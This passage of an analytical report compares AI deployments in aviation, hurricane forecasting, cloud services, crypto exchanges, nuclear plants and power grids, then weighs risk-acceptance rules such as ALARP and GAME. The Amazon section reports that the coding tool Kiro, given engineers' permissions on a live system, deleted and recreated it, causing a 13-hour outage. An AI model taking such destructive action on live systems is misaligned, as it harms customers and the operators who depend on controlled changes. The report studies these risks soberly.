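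Even if the trial had run its full length, it could not have shown much about rare accidents. If none of the 180 rerouted flights had a serious problem, then by the rule of three the failure rate could still be as high as one in 60. If SMART had influenced 100,000 flights during the trial, again without a serious problem, the rate could still be as high as one in 33,000. The case for finishing the evaluation was that 40 more days might have exposed common faults, such as problems with training, data quality or early winter weather, before they reached 21 more centres.

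On 24 November, two dozen House Democrats led by Rick Larsen of Washington complained about the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system". They wrote that they had received no substantive information showing that the FAA had validated the system properly. They also cited reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns, according to *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly. If the reports of retaliation are true, the FAA has discouraged the people most likely to notice SMART's faults from reporting them.

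Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and stressed that controllers remain in charge. That is a reasonable argument for requiring less evidence for SMART than for software that flies an aircraft. But the FAA still needs to show how the tool behaves when its forecasts are wrong, since Boeing also relied on pilots to catch the 737 MAX software's mistakes.

### The ground stop of 13 November

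Three days after the extension, the FAA halted departures across the United States for more than four hours. More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA gave the order, and airlines diverted at least 827 flights. It was the first nationwide ground stop since January 2023, so the timing raised suspicion about the new AI.

Timing is almost the only evidence that SMART caused the nationwide ground stop. In *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026), Duffy says the tool has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems controllers use to track aircraft near airports and between them. Officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in old telecommunications equipment, which made radar data and radio contact unreliable. *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (CBS News, 2026) cites sources who said an update to the network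 linking the air traffic system had caused a reboot, a crash and the outage. The two explanations are compatible, since a crash in one part of a network can overload the rest, and neither involves SMART.

Duffy had an interest in clearing the tool and did so that evening, while the investigation was still open. But the missing connection is a physical fact that investigators can check, and the CBS account came from separate sources. Larsen's letter attributed the ground stop to a telecommunications problem and described it as part of a crisis of confidence in the FAA.

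If the CBS sources are right, the ground stop disrupted the whole country because one update reached a network that everything else relied on. A bad update to SMART, a traffic-planning tool used by 22 centres, could also spread widely before anyone withdrew it. SMART's effect on safety will show up in how often sectors exceed their safe capacity and how often aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Both happen far more often than accidents, so the FAA could compare their rates before and after each centre starts using the tool.

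## Deployments in weather forecasting, online services and power

The FAA may need years to find out whether SMART makes flying safer, but the US National Hurricane Center learns within five days how good a forecast was. While a storm is active, its forecasters issue predictions every six hours of the storm's position and wind speed at eight points between 12 hours and five days ahead. They later compare each prediction with what the storm did. The forecasts have plenty of room to improve. Between 2020 and 2024, the official five-day forecast for Atlantic storms missed the storm's position by an average of 185 nautical miles, or 343 kilometres.

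### DeepMind's hurricane forecasts

In 2025 the center used AI weather models, including one from Google DeepMind, in its live forecasting for the first time. Conventional and AI models both start from current conditions. A conventional model then solves the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer, while an AI model applies patterns learned from decades of past weather, which is much faster.

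The center was cautious at first. In June 2025 its director, Michael Brennan, said that the AI models were experimental and would stay out of the official blend of models that season (FOX Weather, *Bryan Norcross discusses how AI will become critical forecasting tool*). Forecasters began to consult the models as they gained experience with them.

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared the official forecasts with DeepMind's for the same storms. Each cell of the table shows the official forecast's average error, followed by DeepMind's.

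| Days ahead | Atlantic position (nautical miles) | Eastern Pacific position (nautical miles) | Atlantic wind (knots) | Eastern Pacific wind (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 / 26.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| 2 | 49.2 / 41.4 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 3 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 4 | 113.9 / 111.7 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
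| 5 | 168.5 / 173.1 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

For Atlantic storms, the position errors of DeepMind's model were 15 to 18 percent smaller than the forecasters' at one to three days ahead, and slightly larger at five days. In the eastern Pacific, the model's errors were 22 to 27 percent smaller at four and five days ahead. The forecasters predicted winds about as well as the model in the Atlantic and better than the model in the eastern Pacific.

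DeepMind kept its lead in forecasting positions in 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that up to 6 September, its five-day position errors across the Atlantic and Pacific were as much as 30 percent smaller than those of the official forecasts. The two were about equally accurate on wind speed.

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the National Hurricane Center's official forecast is more accurate than any individual model. That may be true over several years, but by the center's own figures, it was not true for Atlantic storm positions in 2025 at any interval up to four days.

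Part of the gap is deliberate, because forecasters change their predictions gradually and accept some loss of accuracy. Models can swing back and forth from one run to the next, and officials can't reverse an evacuation decision every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had by far the smallest position errors, but its early forecasts jumped around much more than the official ones.

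### What two seasons can show

The official forecasters could see DeepMind's predictions, so the table compares people who had the AI with the AI alone. Nobody made official forecasts without it, so the best substitute is the center's earlier record. In 2025, official five-day position errors were 13 percent below the previous five-year average in the Atlantic and 26 percent below it in the eastern Pacific, even though the storms were about as hard to predict as usual at that range. The AI probably contributed, but other models and luck may have too.

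The effective sample is also smaller than the table's 103 three-day Atlantic forecasts, because they came from about a dozen storms and a forecaster who misjudges a storm at noon will probably misjudge it again at six. A second good season would therefore be stronger evidence than another hundred forecasts of the same storms.

Average errors can also hide the most dangerous cases. A storm intensifies rapidly if its winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day, which can turn a manageable storm into a major hurricane just before it reaches land. Rapid intensification happened 23 times in the Atlantic in 2025, and errors in the official wind forecasts were 40 to 50 percent above their usual level at the longer ranges. Cangialosi and colleagues found that between 2023 and 2025, forecasters caught a larger share of these episodes than the models in the comparison did. DeepMind's model was too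 new to be included in much of that comparison.

Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at a related one either. The European weather centre's AI model predicted storm positions about as well as DeepMind's in 2025, but Lowry calls its wind forecasts "absolutely atrocious". They were worse than simple estimates based on how past storms behaved, because the model greatly underestimated how strong storms would become. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the wind error to a third of its previous size when they applied it to the 2025 storms. A forecasting office that had checked only the position forecasts might have trusted the wind forecasts too.

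In October 2026, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the Florida Panhandle (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Other AI models did less well (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*).

The center's arrangement limits the harm from a bad AI forecast. Forecasters still have the conventional models, whose errors tend to differ from the AI's, and they can disregard the AI in the next forecast, six hours later. But both kinds of model start from observations of the same atmosphere, so a gap in those observations could cause errors in both at once. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, told KION that AI models are "kind of a black box" and in some ways harder to use than the conventional ones.

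If the AI keeps predicting position more accurately than the forecasters, a government looking for savings could cut the conventional models or the forecasters. The center could then no longer simply go back to the old method.

### Amazon's AI coding tools

Online services also give quick feedback, because customers notice within minutes when a shop stops taking orders. But a single change can reach millions of them before anyone reacts. Large services are already very reliable. A target of 99.9 percent availability allows less than nine hours of downtime a year, so one 13-hour outage exceeds the year's allowance.

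Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an outage of that length in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, an Amazon AI tool that can write code and carry out changes, work on a live system, which Kiro decided to delete and recreate. The newspaper said this was one of at least two outages involving AI tools.

Amazon blamed "user error", saying that someone had set up the access controls wrongly. It said that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. The company didn't deny that Kiro was involved. According to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a copy of the newspaper's report, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence" and said that any developer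 tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

Amazon and the newspaper also disagree about the second outage. Amazon told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both of Amazon's statements could be true if something went wrong a second time but no AWS customer noticed.

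The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that in both cases the engineers did not need the usual approval from a second person. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. If AWS gave a new tool this access without the usual second check, the way it introduced the tool contributed to the outage, whoever was formally at fault. This holds even though a person with the same permissions could have made the same mistake.

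In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. A briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed changes made with the help of generative AI among the factors, according to another Financial Times report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The newspaper saw two versions of the note and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

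Amazon says that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon doesn't say in its statement which incident this was, so it is unclear whether the tool contributed to the six-hour outage. Amazon also denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI, but Roytburg cites a CNBC report that a senior vice-president planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

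Even on Amazon's account, an advisory tool contributed to a serious incident, although a person made the decision. The engineer could have read the outdated wiki page without any AI, but an old date or the name of a system that no longer exists may reveal that a page is outdated, and a summary can leave out those clues. Amazon also says that its systems let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have, which is a fault in the safeguards around the tool.

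None of this shows whether AI tools make outages more or less common. If engineers used AI for half of all changes, we would expect AI to be involved in about half of all outages even if it had no effect on how often they happen. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but neither side has given the number of changes made with and without them. Ordinary automation can also do more damage. AWS's much larger outage of October 2025 lasted 15 hours and took many companies' services offline, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software.

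### More repairs, more outages

AI can also make a service less reliable without being part of it. In 2026, AI models found thousands of security flaws in widely used software, and administrators had to install patches far more often. Each patch removes a flaw that attackers could use, but the change can also break a working system.

*Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a week in November 2026 when Microsoft, the FAA, United Airlines and the National Security Agency all had network failures. Microsoft's Exchange Online email service was down for nearly a day, leaving 450 million users without access to their inboxes. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, ruled out cyberattacks and said officials believed the outages happened because organisations were repairing flaws on a much larger scale than before.

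That explanation is plausible but unproven. Microsoft blamed two bugs, one that had gone unnoticed for three months and one that appeared the day before the outage. Only the second fits a rushed repair, and Microsoft didn't say that one caused it. Still, an operator that starts using AI to find flaws should expect more changes to its systems and allow time to test them.

### An AI tool as a way in

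On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Binance's preliminary report describes a months-long campaign. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers' methods included a sham recruitment process, a tampered developer tool and misuse of one of Binance's own AI tools. They eventually reached a service that authorises transfers from the exchange's wallets.

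Binance promised in its *Security Incident Update* to cover all losses. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that Binance had replaced 98 percent of the affected assets by 31 October. By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, less than half of what the thieves took. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) points out that freezing assets doesn't return them, and that Binance's report doesn't show an AI planning or carrying out the theft on its own.

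The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element in the theft, and that the other steps needed no AI. Nobody has shown whether the theft would have failed without the tool, so it could have been anything from a small convenience for the attackers to the step that made the theft possible.

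Testing for accidental errors is a poor guide to this kind of failure. The rule of three is valid only if dangerous cases turn up at random, but an attacker looks for the one request in a million that a tool handles badly and sends it deliberately. The tool might even work as intended but carry out instructions from the wrong person. The loss then depends on what the tool can access, however accurate it is.

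Suppose an internal AI assistant saves an exchange $10 million a year in engineers' time. If it also adds 1 in 634 to the yearly chance of a $6.34 billion theft, the added expected loss cancels the saving. A manager who saw only the hours saved would have no reason to suspect a problem for decades. Denying the assistant access to anything that can move money would remove most of the risk while preserving most of the saving.

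### Searching documents at Diablo Canyon

Nuclear operators have mostly kept AI away from anything that controls a reactor. In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) announced that Diablo Canyon, its two-reactor plant in California, would install Neutron Enterprise, a generative AI tool from the company Atomic Canyon. The tool runs on computers at the plant and helps staff search technical reports, procedures and regulations. PG&E has said that the tool doesn't make decisions about operating the reactors.

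A PG&E vice-president estimated in 2025 that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching for documents. If the tool halves that time and an hour is worth $100, it saves $750,000 a year. If it also caused an accident costing as much as Fukushima, $166 billion, once every 220,000 years on average, the expected loss would cancel the saving. By the historical estimates that Downer cites, a two-reactor plant has a serious meltdown every 650 to 1,800 years, so the tool would cancel its saving by increasing that risk by less than 1 percent. Diablo Canyon may be much safer than the historical average, but the break-even point would still be one added accident every 220,000 years.

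A search tool could hardly cause a meltdown by itself. It would have to lead a technician to an outdated procedure, much as Amazon's tool led an engineer to act on an outdated wiki, and every later check would have to miss the mistake. The plant can make this less likely by having the tool show the original document with its revision number and by requiring staff to work from the official copy. An AI that adjusted the reactor could save more money, but operators would be reluctant to use one because it would have far more ways to cause an accident.

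Other AI tools for nuclear plants also do not operate the controls. Idaho National Laboratory has developed software to sort condition reports, in which plant staff record defects and mistakes. Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, has worked with Blue Wave AI Labs to predict how reactor fuel will behave, and its engineers can compare those predictions with measurements from the core. PG&E made its announcement before the tool was in full use, so the benefits it described were forecasts. To show that the tool works, PG&E would need to publish how much search time it saves and how often it returns the wrong document or misses the right one.

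### Grid control rooms

Faults on a power grid show up within seconds and can spread across a continent within minutes. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint task force found several causes, including overgrown trees that touched power lines in Ohio. The alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, the local utility, had also stopped working, and the operators didn't realise this for more than an hour. Meanwhile, bad data had disabled a monitoring tool at the regional coordinator, which might otherwise have noticed the danger.

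The alarm software was conventional, and its maker, GE Energy, said it had run more than three million hours without showing the fault. By the rule of three, that record rules out only failure rates above one in a million hours. An AI alarm would need a separate signal to show it was still working.

Grid operators have also started by using AI for paperwork. In 2025 the California Independent System Operator, which manages most of the state's grid, announced a pilot of Genie, a generative AI tool that analyses reports of equipment outages and maintenance, which engineers had been searching by hand. If a summary omits an important outage, operators could be left with a false picture of the grid, as in 2003, whereas a wrongly mentioned outage wastes a few minutes. There were no results yet when the pilot was announced. A fair test would be for engineers to read a sample of the reports without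 the tool and count what it left out.

In 2019, Google and DeepMind reported that AI predictions of wind-farm output 36 hours ahead had raised the value of the electricity by roughly 20 percent, compared with making no delivery promises. The figure therefore doesn't show how much better the AI was than an ordinary forecast. It also measures the seller's income, so it doesn't show whether the predictions had any effect on blackouts.

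So far, AI has operated power grids mostly in simulators. France's grid operator, RTE, has run competitions in which AI programs try to keep a simulated grid from collapsing.

### Comparing the cases

The table covers only AI deployments, not conventional software such as the 2003 alarm. Headroom here includes room to save time and money as well as to prevent accidents.

| Case | Headroom | When errors show | How far a failure spreads | Reversal | Outcome |
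|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane forecasts | Large | Within five days | Everyone relying on a storm's forecast | Easy while other models run | Better positions, similar winds |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Unpublished | Minutes to hours | One service in one region | Took 13 hours | Outage; AI's role disputed |
| Amazon, March 2026 | Unpublished | Minutes | Potentially the whole shopping site | Up to six hours | One incident followed bad AI advice |
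| Binance | Unpublished | Possibly months | The exchange's wallets | Less than half frozen | $6.34 billion stolen; AI's share unknown |
| Diablo Canyon | Search time; few accidents | Possibly years | One plant | Easy: search by hand | Announcement gave forecasts only |
| California grid pilot | Reading time; few blackouts | Minutes to months | Potentially a whole region | Easy while staff can read the reports | Announcement preceded results |
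| Wind-power forecasts | Lost income | Within two days | The wind farms using them | Easy: use another forecast | 20% more value, against a weak baseline |

Hurricane forecasts have a lot of room to improve, their errors show up quickly, and using AI for them is easy to reverse, so the center could learn from the AI's mistakes while keeping the harm tolerable. Diablo Canyon's tool has little room to reduce accidents, and its rare dangerous errors could take years to appear. The hurricane results are therefore a poor guide to what an AI would do in a reactor's control room.

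### Failures make news

Newspapers report AI failures, but they have nothing to report when an AI works for five years without trouble. Suppose that 1,000 companies add an AI tool and ten of them, or 1 percent, have a serious failure. If the press covers eight of the failures and ten of the successes, a reader sees 18 cases, and 44 percent of them are failures.

Classification adds to the problem. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) is an entry in a public database of AI incidents. Its AI-written summary classifies the December outage as a Kiro malfunction, although it also includes Amazon's explanation that user error was to blame. A count of the database's entries would include this disputed case but not the times Kiro changed a live system without trouble.

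Selective reporting can also make AI look better than it is. Vendors publish their best results, companies rarely announce near misses, and Amazon might never have discussed the December outage in public if a newspaper had not asked about it. The cases in the table are not a random sample either, because each one left enough of a public record to examine. They are useful for understanding how AI helps or causes harm, but not for estimating how often it does either.

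Measuring a rate reliably requires counting every case, whatever the result. The MASAI trial did this for breast screening, and the National Hurricane Center publishes the errors of its individual official forecasts back to 1970. Amazon could settle much of the argument about its coding tools by publishing outages per 10,000 changes with and without AI, grouped by how risky the changes were.

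## Choosing a rule for the decision

Even if Amazon published those outage rates, somebody would still have to decide how much added risk is acceptable. Courts, regulators and economists have produced several rules for this, which can lead to opposite decisions about the same AI. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists four rules that developers can choose from under one international standard for automated driving.

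The invented operation shows how the rules differ. Suppose the AI prevents 15 deaths a year, as before, but its rate of new accidents could be anywhere from a tenth of the break-even rate to ten times that rate. The AI would then cause between 1.5 and 150 deaths a year, so the yearly total could fall from 100 to 86.5 or rise to 235.

### Expected costs and benefits

The US Flood Control Act of 1936 made cost-benefit analysis a legal test by requiring the benefits of a federal flood project to exceed its costs. The analyst weights the costs and benefits of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the best total. Neither supporters nor opponents of an option have a special burden of proof. The main argument for the method is that money spent on one risk can't be spent on others.

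A range is not enough to calculate an average, so the analyst also has to judge how likely each rate is. Suppose the rate is equally likely to fall within any doubling in the range. The AI then has an even chance of saving lives, but its average rate is 2.15 times the break-even rate, because the high rates are much further from break-even than the low ones. Expected deaths rise by 17 a year, so the operator should refuse. If the rate had to be at one end of the range or the other, the operator would need to be 91 percent sure that it was at the lower end before approving.

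Including other benefits reverses the answer. If the AI also saves a minute per flight, that time is worth about $1 billion a year. The 17 extra deaths count as a cost of $244 million at the US value of a statistical life. The net benefit is then about $760 million, even though the AI probably makes the operation more dangerous on average.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The British rule comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses the phrase "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, for this rule. Under the judgment, quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave a measure out only if there is a "gross disproportion between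 them". The burden of proof is on the owner.

HSE says it has no formula for judging gross disproportion and that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on the factors to consider. Its nuclear inspectors start from ratios suggested in a submission to a 1987 inquiry: costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones.

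The rule can require an operator to buy a safety tool. If the AI were certain to save 15 lives a year and cause no accidents, its benefit would be $213 million a year at the American value. With a factor of two, the operator would have to install it unless it cost more than about $426 million a year. But this AI is expected to increase deaths, so the rule does not require the operator to install it.

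If the operator still wants the AI because it saves fuel, the rule applies to the AI's safeguards. A safeguard that halved the AI's expected new deaths would save 16 lives a year, so the operator would have to pay up to about $460 million a year for it. HSE adds that a cost-benefit analysis cannot be the only argument and cannot undermine established good practice. An operator who wanted to replace a standard human check with the AI would therefore need more than a calculation of the wages saved to justify it.

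Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, explain that ALARP applies only between two limits. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and below the lower one, nobody needs to consider further measures. Under HSE's limit, an accident that kills 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. The invented operation has one such accident every year, but HSE meant the limit for a single industrial site. A site with the same accident rate per run would reach the limit at 2,000 runs a year, so anyone who borrows such a number has to check what it was meant to cover.

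The test is also under political pressure. In November 2025 a British government taskforce called for "a radical reset" of nuclear regulation. Nail (2025) expects the taskforce's recommendation on proportionality to matter well beyond the nuclear industry, in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*. Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports that the government will define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. A lower factor would reduce what an operator has to spend on safeguards for an AI, even if the AI and its risks stayed the same.

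### At least as good as the old system

French law has a comparative rule for railways, metros and trams, known as GAME or GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least equivalent" and "overall at least as good". *Décret 2022-664* (2022) requires anyone who changes a railway line to keep its overall safety at least equivalent to the existing level, or to that of lines with comparable services. The project's promoter must show this, and an approved independent body evaluates the evidence for larger projects.

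"Overall" means a weakness in one part of the system can be offset by an improvement in another. However, STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the French agency that oversees urban rail, does not allow improvements in accidents that hurt one person at a time to offset a higher risk of collisions, derailments or fires. An AI that kept 20 people a year from falling under trains but caused one collision every ten years that killed 100 would fail this test even though it saved lives on average. The guide also forbids counting the people who become safer by switching from cars to the new system, because that would weaken the standards for new systems.

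In the invented operation, the AI might result in anywhere from 13.5 fewer deaths a year to 135 more. The promoter can't show equivalence, so the decision should wait for more evidence. One accepted way to show equivalence is to compare the system with a similar one already in use. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), which covers automated road transport, requires that such a reference system have operated satisfactorily for at least two years. Over two years in an operation as large as the invented one, an AI that caused accidents at ten times the break-even rate would have only a 5 percent chance of causing none, but an AI at twice the break-even rate would have a 55 percent chance. A two-year record would therefore probably reveal the worst AIs but miss many other harmful ones.

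A similar rule for driverless cars is called "positive risk balance". *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines it as a lower risk of injury and death than with a state-of-the-art vehicle driven by a human. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that an influential industry white paper adopted this goal without making clear how it relates to its own definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk. A car could be safer than the average driver and still have a defect that its maker could have fixed cheaply.

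### The German limit on individual risk

The German rule, minimum endogenous mortality, starts from the death rate of the people least likely to die. According to Haugen and Rausand, "endogenous" deaths are those due to technology in a broad sense, including work, transport and sport. The rate is lowest between the ages of 5 and 15, and the rule puts it at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new transport system may add no more than a twentieth of that rate, or 1 in 100,000 a year, to anyone's risk. The applicant must calculate the risk and show that it is below the limit.

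Suppose a new accident kills everyone on board. At ten times the break-even rate, the AI adds a risk of 1.5 in 10 million per run, so a passenger could make 66 trips a year before reaching the limit. If no passenger travelled more often than that, the operator could approve the AI even if it more than doubled total deaths. A commuter who made 450 trips a year would face almost seven times the limit at ten times the break-even rate, but would stay within it at the break-even rate.

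This result is lenient because the limit doesn't depend on how safe the old operation was or how many people use it. If ten million people each faced the permitted extra risk, 100 of them would die from it each year. The limit helps protect heavily exposed people, such as crews and commuters, but it wasn't meant to preserve the safety record of a very safe operation.

### Non-inferiority trials

Medical researchers use non-inferiority trials when a new treatment has another advantage, such as being cheaper or easier to take, and they want to check that it isn't much worse than the old one. They set a margin in advance and assume the new treatment is worse by more than that margin until the sponsor produces enough data to reject the assumption. The MASAI breast-screening trial used this design, with a margin of 20 percent for interval cancers.

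With the same margin, the invented operation could have at most 1.2 accidents a year. Even if the AI's true rate were at the bottom of the range, the operator would need about 60 years of data for an 80 percent chance of passing at 95 percent confidence. The operator could more practically test something more common. If some kind of near miss happened 1,000 times as often as accidents and rose and fell with them, about three weeks of data would be enough. But an AI could reduce familiar near misses and still cause accidents that have no such warning signs, as the 737 MAX software did.

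Choosing the margin also means deciding how many more deaths to accept. A 20 percent margin would allow up to 20 more a year. If the operator compared each update only with the version before, three updates that were each 20 percent worse could raise the accident rate by 73 percent. Medical statisticians call this problem biocreep. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that mature industries apply their acceptance rules against a stable baseline. For an AI that changes every few months, the stable baseline is the operation's record from before it used any AI.

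### Rules that give the worst outcomes more weight

Some people would rather have ten accidents that kill 100 people each than one that kills 1,000. *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion* (Momal, 2014) traces a version of this preference in nuclear safety to the early British engineer F. R. Farmer, who drew a diagram relating the frequency of accidents to their severity.

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, makes the preference precise. It is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1 percent of years. Suppose the AI prevents 15 deaths a year but causes an accident that kills 1,000 people once every 67 years. Expected deaths stay at 100 a year, but the average in the worst 1 percent of years rises from about 440 to about 1,140.

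The measure can also be applied to uncertainty about the AI's accident rate. If each doubling of that rate is again counted as equally likely, then in the worst tenth of the possibilities the AI adds an average of 105 deaths a year, net of those it prevents. An operator whose limit on the average loss in that tenth was below 105 deaths a year would refuse to add the AI. But someone has to choose both the tenth and the limit, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one choice over another.

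There is also a moral objection to giving large accidents more weight. *VSL vs. the Social Welfare Function Approach* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) discusses both aversion to catastrophe and a preference for spreading risk fairly, which can conflict. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that a consistent preference for spreading risk equally leads to favouring one large accident over several small ones with the same expected deaths. A passenger is also no worse off dying with 999 others than with 99. The better argument for extra weight is that a very large accident does further damage, for example by overwhelming hospitals or closing an industry, and an analyst can count much of that directly.

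### Can the worst case outweigh everything else?

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in a 2009 paper on climate change that extreme outcomes can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. Even if a process rarely produces extremes, an analyst estimating its variability from a few observations must allow for having underestimated it, which makes the forecast heavy-tailed, or "fat-tailed" in Weitzman's term. Weitzman combined such a forecast with the standard economic assumption that the harm from lost consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected loss is then infinite, and so is the amount society should pay to reduce it.

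William Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the result holds only under special conditions, including that assumption about consumption close to zero. People accept small added risks of death every day, so they evidently don't treat even their own death as an infinite loss. Robert Pindyck argued in the same year that with a limit on the loss, fat tails don't necessarily justify more action than thin ones. He also argued that society faces several possible catastrophes and can't spend most of its income on each. Weitzman accepted that a limit makes the answer finite, but was concerned that the answer then depends heavily on the limit, which nobody knows how to set.

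For an AI addition, the maximum possible loss also affects the break-even rate. Suppose each new accident kills at least 100 people, and the chance of killing more than a given number is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Raising the maximum toll from 1,000 to a million then raises the average from 316 deaths to 10,000 and makes the break-even rate 32 times lower. Weitzman's problem is therefore much more serious for a power grid than for a single airliner.

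*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the same difficulty for advanced AI models, where even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe makes the severity seem infinite, and suggests ALARP as a remedy. ALARP turns attention to specific safeguards. But if the harm averted were infinite, no safeguard's cost could be grossly disproportionate to it, so someone still has to set a finite limit on the value assigned to the loss.

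### Precaution and the risks of refusing

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle comes from the 1992 UN conference in Rio de Janeiro. As Haugen and Rausand report, governments that face a risk of serious or permanent harm to the environment should not delay cost-effective measures just because the science is unsettled. This weak version does not shift the burden of proof. A stronger version, which a group of scientists and activists adopted at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998, puts the burden on whoever proposes the activity.

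Under the strong version, the operator of the invented system would have to refuse the AI until its supplier showed that it was safe. Under the weak version, the operator could add it with safeguards. Haugen and Rausand report that HSE reads the principle more narrowly and reserves it for cases where there is good reason to think serious harm might occur and the uncertainty is too great for an ordinary risk assessment. A range from a tenth of the break-even rate to ten times it is wide, but still narrow enough to calculate with, so HSE might not apply the principle.

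In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version rules out every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who holds back a new drug until it is proven safe protects people from side effects but lets others die of the disease. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to offer guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others, especially familiar ones. In the invented operation, refusing a good AI would result in up to 13.5 more deaths a year, and nobody would know which people the AI would have saved.

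Sunstein is right that refusing the AI can also harm people, but the two risks in this case are unequal. The AI could prevent at most 13.5 deaths a year and cause as many as 135. Years of service support the old accident rate, while there is almost no evidence for the new one. Sunstein supports a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators also count the downsides of precaution. Where accidents are common, as in surgery or driving, refusing AI can easily do more harm than adding it.

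### Why the answers differ

The table shows where each rule leads for the invented operation with the uncertain AI.

| Rule | Who must prove what | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | Nobody has a special burden | Refuse: 17 more deaths a year |
| Costs and benefits, including a minute saved per flight | Nobody has a special burden | Approve: $760 million a year ahead |
| British (ALARP) | Operator: that a rejected safeguard costs far too much | No duty to add the AI; if added, strong safeguards |
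| French (GAME) | Promoter: overall safety at least equivalent | More evidence |
| German (endogenous mortality) | Applicant: each person's added risk below the limit | Approve up to 66 trips a year; more evidence for commuters |
| Non-inferiority, 20% margin | Sponsor: not worse by more than the margin | More evidence: about 60 years |
| Conditional value at risk, worst tenth | Depends on who sets the limit | Refuse unless the limit is 105 deaths or more |
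| Precaution, strong version | Supplier: that the AI is safe | Refuse for now |
| Precaution, weak version | Burden unchanged | Approve with safeguards |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the rules count. Only two rules lead to approval without conditions on safeguards, one that counts money alongside lives and one that considers one passenger at a time. Every rule that compares total deaths with those under the old operation leads to refusal or a demand for evidence.

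The rest comes from the burden of proof, which matters more as accidents become rarer. With plenty of data, the operator would soon learn the AI's true accident rate, and it would hardly matter who had the burden. When proof takes 60 years, whoever has to provide it almost always loses, so requiring proof of safety effectively bans the AI and requiring proof of harm effectively permits it.

### Should "slightly better" be enough?

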